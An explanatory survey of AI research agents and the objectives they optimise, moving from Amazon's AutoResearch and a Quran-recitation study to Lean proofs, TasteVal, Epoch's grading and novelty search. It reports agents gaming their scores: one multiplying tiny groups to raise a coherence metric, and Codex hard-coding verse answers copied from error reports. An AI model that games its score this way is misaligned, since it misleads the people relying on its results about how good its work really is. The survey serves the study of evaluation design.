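A team at Amazon ran the loop for twelve weeks on two parts of its book recommendation system. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 220 experiments.

The first part represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, so that books the same customers buy are close together. The score, Recall@6, is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books nearest to one they have bought. Engineers had spent four weeks tuning this part by hand. An experiment took 9 to 19 hours, compared with five minutes in Karpathy's setup.

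| Set-up | Best Recall@6 | Relative to hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, by hand | 3.79% | 1.00 |
| Agent that edits only settings and model design | 3.73% | 0.98 |
| Agent that rewrites the whole training script | 4.17% | 1.10 |
| The same, with a second agent that repairs its code before each run | 5.48% | 1.45 |
| The same, with a critic as well | 6.90% | 1.82 |

The critic was another AI model, which intervened only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments. Its most useful message was that the problem was the input data, not the model, and that the agent should describe each book by the books people buy with it. Recall@6 rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three experiments.

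The objective was the same throughout, so the early plateau came from the search, in which the agent kept making small variations on one idea. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) found a similar pattern on Karpathy's own task, where an agent tried many kinds of change in the first 60 or so rounds and later narrowed to a few.

The table does not prove that the critic caused the improvement, because the team added the agents one after another and each new set-up built on earlier discoveries. The 6.90% is the best result from 11 test dates, which is another case of the winner's curse. The average was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned result.

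In the second part of the system, the search worked but the score was at fault. The task was to sort millions of books into groups, subgroups and smaller subgroups. The score, *weighted coherence*, measured how similar the books in a group were at each level:

$$0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

The agent raised the metric by creating more and more groups, since books in a tiny group are bound to be alike. Many of the deepest groups ended up with a single book, which made them useless for browsing. The agent optimised the metric without checking whether it was the right one, which Chandran and colleagues call *metric fixation*.

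The team limited the number of levels and added targets for genre and group size. None of the 15 runs met all three targets at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the targets conflict, and they built a separate step outside the model to handle the conflict. More than 150 failed attempts by one kind of agent are good evidence of a conflict but not proof, since the same agents had also missed improvements that they could reach with a critic's hint.

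Metric fixation can still occur with a single score, and is harder to see, but Chandran and colleagues say that the first part could not suffer from it because it had only one score. They acknowledge that neither score had been compared with what customers did, and that live tests were still under way.

The first part also shows that an agent can do more than optimise its metric. During an unrelated experiment, the agent found that 83% of books had no representation because nobody had bought them together with another book. Without being asked, it designed a way to place them using their descriptions, which did not raise Recall@6. The agent could find the gap because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

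*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) names the two failures. A system lacks *generative taste* if it rarely proposes anything new, and lacks *evaluative taste* if its score is far from true quality. A critic can help with the first problem, but the second requires a better score or a person who looks at the results.

### Memorised verses

The loop can also reward an agent for learning the answers. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, on an app that helps people memorise the Quran. Given an error-prone transcript, the software has to work out which verses the person recited and where each begins, and reject recordings that are not recitations. The score adds up the errors on these three tasks, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.

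Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's Codex each did three runs from the same blank file, limited to an hour or 30 experiments per run. Both developed much the same method. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and refused to write special rules for single recordings. Codex ran up to 30 and reached a score ten times better, largely by writing the answers to particular recordings into its code. Codex's three programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers, and Claude's contained none.

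The test made this easy because it scored the agents on the same 258 recordings they were working on and printed the correct verses in its error reports. The instructions did not forbid using those verses. In a second study, the researchers held back 107 recordings, removed the answers from the error reports, told both agents about the hidden recordings and isolated each run from the others.

| Average over three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
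|---|---|---|
| First study, score on visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, score on hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, without the error for failing to reject a recording | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex wrote no answers into its code this time. Which agent looks better depends on the row. Codex's total on the hidden recordings is higher because it accepted one recording that was not a recitation. There were only two such recordings, so accepting one added 0.5 to a run's score. On the other two jobs, Codex's programs were more accurate and more consistent than Claude's, which the researchers had not expected.

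Because they made four changes at once, nobody can tell which one stopped the memorising. Three runs per agent on one task are also too little evidence to establish a lasting difference between the two products. The result does show that a higher score in the first study did not indicate a better program. Wei points out that memorising is harmless when the goal is to solve a single problem, such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The Quran app, however, has to work on new recordings.

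With a reliable test, the loop worked very well. The best program scored 0.079 on the hidden recordings, compared with 0.760 for the existing software, which people had improved over months but never tuned for this score. The app now uses the agent's version.

### The inversion problem

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes a case where hidden test data would not have helped. The researchers asked an agent to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns around the world. The model predicted too much fire in places that rarely burn. The obvious fix was to lower its predictions, but that also lowered them in boreal (northern) forests, which do burn.

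| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger correction | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler correction | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The stronger correction has the higher overall score, although it makes the predictions for boreal forests much worse. Srinivasan and Paragiri call this an *inversion*, because the average ranks the two candidates in the wrong order. Suppose a score is the average of 20 regions. If one region falls by 0.086 and another rises by 0.100, the average rises by 0.0007, the same as the gap between the candidates here.

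After the agent had finished, a second AI model reviewed the regional results, rejected the stronger correction and accepted the gentler one. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the agent optimising the score should not make such decisions. Their evidence is one clean example, and both candidates scored so close to the original model overall that neither was clearly an improvement.

The reviewer could spot the damage because people had already divided the world into regions and decided that boreal forests mattered. After that, a fixed rule could also catch it by rejecting any candidate that lowers a protected region's score by more than, say, 0.02, though the rule wouldn't protect a region that nobody had listed. A limit of this kind would have kept harmful posts off the top of Facebook's feed.

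### Proofs: an exact verifier

Formal proofs avoid nearly all of these problems. Lean checks every step, so a proof cannot pass just because it is persuasive or fits a particular set of examples. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for a person to check by hand. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

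The checker establishes that the proof proves the statement it was given, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what mathematicians intend. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a known series of "trivial" zeros, has a real part of exactly 1/2. A version that covered only zeros with a real part above 1 would be easy to prove, because there are none. Lean would accept the proof, even though it would be worthless as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

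Mathematicians had written a formal statement of the hypothesis by 2025, the year before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how they added it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A statement written for general use is a useful safeguard because its writers have no reason to make it easy for a particular prover. Similarly, on Lean's public leaderboard for AI, people review each new problem carefully and a program verifies the solutions.

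A proof checker also fails one of Wei's conditions. It gives no partial credit, so it cannot rank unfinished proofs by how close they are to success. An objective can therefore be exact and still give an optimiser little guidance. The checker also does not measure everything mathematicians value. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks confirmed both the original proof and a 76,000-line version. Both pass, although the shorter one would be much easier to study.

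### Research quality: nothing to call

Most research has no such checker. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, observe that the intended reward for a research agent is that "the science got better", and there is no program to call for that. Developers use four substitutes:

- whether the agent finished the task, which it can do with an invalid comparison
- whether the expected files exist, which does not show that they support the conclusion
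- whether the software passes its tests, which it can do while analysing the wrong data
- whether an AI judge likes the write-up, which is the part the agent can most easily polish

Even the best judge cannot detect some faults from the finished work alone. Suppose a plan calls for 24 runs, 4 of them fail, and the paper reports the other 20. Those 20 results may be consistent, and a reader who has not seen the plan cannot know that any are missing.

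Waks and Glocker illustrated this with eight small studies, each containing one fault they had planted. They had 18 AI models review the studies without the full plan. When a study contradicted itself, for example by making a broad claim based on narrow evidence, at least 16 of the 18 models detected the fault. When something was missing, only one or two did. A simple program that compared each study with its approved plan detected all eight faults.

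They acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The program had information that the models lacked, and it applied a rule written for the fault in question. The models were also told to abstain if they could not tell, and none declared a faulty study sound. But the argument about missing runs does not depend on the experiment.

Their remedy is to set the plan in advance and check the work against it. A program can then verify part of the research's quality, but a study can follow its plan exactly and still be wrong or pointless. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, add that the importance of a result may become clear only years later, so no score available at the time can measure it.

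### When only part of the goal has a score

Two tests from autumn 2026 show how much the missing part matters. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. They gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, each with a score to improve. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. If a model reached a human expert's score with half the computation, they counted it as having twice the expert's "experimental taste".

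Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, and that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The human attempts came from 24 experts, with at least two for each task, so the best attempt may fall short of what the best people in the field could do. More importantly, the researchers chose the problems and the scores. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal does not test it.

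For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Epoch found that on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to grade themselves would not have been an adequate substitute for grading by hand.

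TasteVal and Epoch's test used different tasks and standards, so the contrast between their results is only suggestive. The contrast does fit the Amazon results, where agents improved a given score well but needed outside help to change direction or question the score. *rTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness at an earlier stage of research. Agents read a new paper and proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments. They were worse at judging their proposals than at making them, and a team of agents did no better on average than a single agent.

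*rTaste* also cites a METR assessment of the agents used at four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of the companies relied on the agents to set research agendas. Setting an agenda means judging questions before there are any results to score. Some researchers argue that a search for discoveries does better with no target at all.

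## Novelty search and Picbreeder: improvement without a stated objective

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, computer scientists who study searches modelled on natural evolution, make the best-known case against setting a target. They argue that a search for something ambitious can do better if it ignores the goal. According to Matuschak's reading notes on their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they accept objectives for modest goals but see them as obstacles to discovery and invention.

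The argument grew out of Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. Small neural networks drew 15 images, and a visitor picked the most appealing ones. The site then made random changes to the networks behind them to produce the next generation. Visitors could also publish images for other people to breed from. Some visitors had an aim, but the site as a whole had none, as Woolley and Stanley point out in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011).

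*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes how Stanley was breeding new images from one that looked like an alien face, until the eyes moved down and became the wheels of a car. Someone who wanted a car would probably not have started from a face. The surprise gave Stanley the idea for *novelty search*, which selects whatever differs most from earlier results.

### Deception

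A goal can mislead a search even when the designers measure it perfectly. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around people's fingers when they try to pull them out. To get free, they first have to push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse.

Lehman and Stanley call a problem *deceptive* if following the score is unlikely to lead to a solution in a reasonable time. In a maze, for example, a dead end may stop just short of the goal, while the right route starts by leading away from it. A program that selects the robots that finish nearest the goal will keep those that enter the dead end and discard those that have begun the right route. Lehman and Stanley call intermediate results that can lead to a solution, such as the discarded robots, *stepping stones*.

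Unlike the CoastRunners score, a deceptive objective ranks the finished result correctly, since a robot at the goal gets the highest possible score, but it ranks the steps towards that result in the wrong order. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because distance from the goal then gives less information about which way to go.

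### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, and the search changed the networks.

1. Each robot moves through the maze for a fixed time. The program records its *behaviour*, which here means only the place where it finishes.
2. The program compares this place with those of the other current robots and with an archive of earlier ones. The robot's novelty score is its average distance from its nearest neighbours.
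3. If the score is above a set threshold, the behaviour goes into the archive.
4. The robots with the highest scores become parents, and random changes to their networks produce the next robots.

In symbols, the novelty of a behaviour $x$ is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbour and $k$ is the number of neighbours that count. In the maze, "dist" is the squared distance. With $k$ at 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores about 4.7. One that finishes in an empty corridor, 10, 11 and 12 units from its neighbours, scores about 122.

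The goal does not appear in the formula. The program still checks whether any robot has reached the goal, to determine when to stop, but this check does not affect which robots become parents.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with two otherwise identical searches, one that chose the robots nearest the goal as parents and one that chose parents at random. The table shows how many of 40 runs solved each maze.

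| Parents chosen by | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Chance | 21 | 4 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as goal-directed search. On the hard maze, goal-directed search did no better than random selection. Novelty search succeeded because robots soon ended up in all the places that were easy to reach, and after that a robot could score well for novelty only by getting round more walls.

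The hard maze is weak evidence about problems in general, since Lehman and Stanley designed it to be deceptive. Their other test, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk, was a standard problem. Novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for a search that rewarded distance. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall as far forward as possible, which is a poor starting point for walking.

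### Aiming at pictures people had already bred

Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's software to try to breed six of its images again, with each image as a target. Instead of visitors, a program chose the images that most resembled the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 images.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
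|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The ancestors of the Skull image on Picbreeder looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A program searching for a skull would have discarded them. Woolley and Stanley therefore argue that a better method of comparing images would not have helped, because it would have penalised these ancestors even more.

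The comparison favours Picbreeder, because Woolley and Stanley took their targets from images its users had already found. They acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that resemblance to the Skull is a poor guide to reaching it, but it doesn't show that ignoring the Skull works better. Woolley and Stanley reply that a search like Picbreeder's should be judged by whether it keeps producing interesting images. That standard is reasonable for exploration, but it doesn't help someone who needs a particular image.

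Later methods did reach the targets. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's settings at once to reduce the error, works well when the network's structure is fixed. Some of the earlier failure was therefore due to the search method rather than to having a target.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train a network that reproduced the Skull exactly, but the network split single concepts into disconnected pieces and tangled them with others. The Picbreeder network was much tidier, and changing one of its settings was more likely to vary the picture meaningfully. So two results with the same score can differ in how easily someone can build on them. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that Picbreeder's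 search is better than ordinary training, and their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture.

### Keeping the best of each kind

*Quality-diversity* search looks for results that are both good and different from one another. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) describes its aim as finding the largest possible set of such results in one run. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best result in each. For every cell $N_i$, it looks for

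$$\max_{\theta}\ Q(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad b_\theta \in N_i$$

where $Q(\theta)$ is the quality of design $\theta$ and $b_\theta$ is its behaviour.

An engineer looking for strong brackets might have a program sort them into cells by height and weight. The program keeps only the strongest bracket in each cell, so a new one that holds 40 kg would replace one that holds 30 kg but not one that holds 50 kg. If the cell is empty, the program keeps the new bracket even if a heavier one in another cell holds 200 kg. The weaker bracket may turn out to be a stepping stone to a better design, and the engineer can decide later how heavy the bracket can be.

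A *minimal criterion* is even more permissive. As Hamidi and Deacon explain, it only separates viable candidates from unviable ones and does not rank the viable ones. Lehman and Stanley see natural evolution this way, since every lineage has to reproduce but can live in very different ways. Hamidi and Deacon use the same idea to argue that an animal's drives are thresholds.

### What the designer still chooses

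The results of novelty search depend on how the designer describes behaviour. Lehman and Stanley recorded where each robot finished, which suits a task of reaching a place. When they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots in opposite parts of the maze could be the same distance from the goal, so the program treated them as alike and lost some of the stepping stones.

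They reply that the description need not be precise. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path, or 400 numbers, did not significantly slow the search, and neither did most coarse grids. With a grid of only 16 squares, novelty search took about three times as long but still did much better than a search that aimed for the goal. The designer still needs some idea of which differences matter, and may not have one on an unfamiliar problem.

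Novelty search also does poorly when there are too many ways to be different. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could score well for novelty by wandering off into the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. They point out that goal-directed search did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100. A minimal criterion might help, for instance by rejecting any robot that finishes outside the maze.

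Random noise causes a similar problem, because a program that looks only for novelty can get stuck watching static, which never repeats. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) calls this the "noisy TV" problem. One proposed remedy is to look for things that are learnable as well as new. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) considers measuring "interestingness" the main challenge for such searches, since most ways of being different lead to nothing interesting. Picbreeder avoided this problem by having people judge what was interesting.

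Someone also has to recognise a useful result. Lehman and Stanley concede that novelty search can continue long after a robot has solved the maze, producing robots that stop in slightly different places and are of little interest. They reject the conclusion that novelty search is "better" than aiming for a goal, and suggest using it to find a rough solution that a goal-directed search can then refine.

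### The least an improvement loop needs

Novelty search has an objective even though it has no stated goal, because it uses a novelty score to choose which of two robots becomes a parent. Lehman and Stanley call novelty a proxy for stepping stones. Picbreeder had no score, and its visitors only had to pick the images they preferred, without saying why or by how much.

An improvement loop therefore needs a source of new candidates and a rule for accepting one over another. The rule can be a score, a comparison or a pass mark. Without a rule, the candidates still change, but nothing makes later ones better than earlier ones. Someone who checks them all may still find a good one by luck, as the random search did in the mazes.

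A comparison is enough only if it is consistent. Suppose a team scores three web pages on speed, clarity and looks, and replaces its current page with any page that scores better on at least two of these criteria.

| Page | Speed | Clarity | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on speed and looks, B beats C on speed and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and looks. A team that starts with C will switch to B, then to A, then back to C, and it can repeat this cycle forever while recording every switch as an improvement. No single score could reproduce these choices, because cyclic preferences violate transitivity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

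The loop can even make the page worse. If the new B scores 0.1 lower on every measure than the B in the table, the new A 0.2 lower and the new C 0.3 lower, each still beats the page before it on two measures. The team ends up with a page that is worse than the original C on every measure.

The cycle would stop if each new page had to beat every page the team had used before, but the final choice would then depend on where the team started. If it started with C, it would accept B but reject A, because A loses to C. If it started with A, it would accept C but reject B. The team could instead keep all three pages, as Picbreeder kept every published image, and put off the choice.

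Lehman and Stanley report that programs evolved by competing against one another also sometimes cycle through the same behaviours without making further progress. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always plays paper beats one that always plays rock, loses to scissors, and becomes useful again once rock has replaced scissors.

### AI agents without a target

Earle and colleagues tested whether AI models that can interpret images could replace Picbreeder's visitors. They asked the models to follow their own preferences. The models often published dozens of near-copies of the same picture. On a measure of visual variety, the models' collection scored 0.614, compared with 0.681 for the human collection and 0.612 for random choices.

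Giving the models up to 1,000 different personalities raised visual variety to 0.665. Variety in the captions that an AI model wrote for the images rose to 0.734, slightly above the human figure of 0.730. But 10–20% of the images were now unreadable patterns. These probably raised the caption score because a model can describe noise in many ways, so a measure of variety can fail as a proxy too.

Research agents show the same tendency to repeat themselves. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas from 155 research areas with papers by people, and found that the ideas did not substantially widen the range of research. *SwarmResearch* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling its organising agent to maintain a diverse population of ideas. That agent is not allowed to tell the other agents which ideas to work on.

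Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave agents research questions from three recent papers but no score to improve. They hid the papers' findings and turned off web access. In their system, Station, several agents choose their own directions and read one another's results. The agents rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, while two systems with central control found 14% to 21%.

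Two additions to Station helped keep the agents on course. A supervising agent made the others stick to their chosen directions for a minimum period, and regular prompts asked them whether a human researcher would find the work important. Without these additions, the agents recovered 57.9% of the findings on one task, down from 75.8%.

The agents still drifted towards whatever was easy to measure, which Du and Chung call the *streetlight effect*, after the habit of searching where the light is good. On one task, they were supposed to explain how a type of neural network remembers things, but they often worked on improving its memory instead, because that gave them a score. They recovered only 41.9% of the findings. An author of one of the original papers rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond that paper, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

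Station's agents had no metric, but people had chosen the questions, and the hidden findings served as an answer key. In two further tasks without an answer key, Du and Chung went through the agents' results themselves to find the interesting ones. One result seems to be a new discovery about how traits pass from one language model to another.

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between a fixed target and none. It compares research to *fuzz testing*, in which a program feeds altered inputs to software in search of bugs. Most inputs reveal no bug, so the program also tracks which parts of the code each input reaches and uses that to choose the next one. The paper calls for research agents to have a similar signal of progress, and for a separate test, hidden from the agents, to decide what counts as a discovery.

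He and colleagues tried this on an agent that had to work out the laws of a simulated world with three hidden kinds of particle. After each experiment, the agent saw how badly its current theory fitted the data and which conditions it had already tested. Its final explanation scored 1.0, compared with 0.4 without this information, and the pass mark was 0.75. They made only a single pair of runs, and they call the result an existence proof, not an evaluation.

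They also answer the objection that their proposal is "novelty search or quality-diversity with extra steps". They argue that those methods score candidates against a description of the goal, whereas a fuzzer records only what an input did. This does not fit the maze experiments, where the novelty score depended only on where the robots finished. Lehman and Stanley had also already separated the test for success from the score that guided the search.

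He and colleagues do not give up the goal altogether, since people still state the research problem at the start and make sure the final test is sound. The proposal does not cover agents that change the problem or redefine what counts as a discovery.
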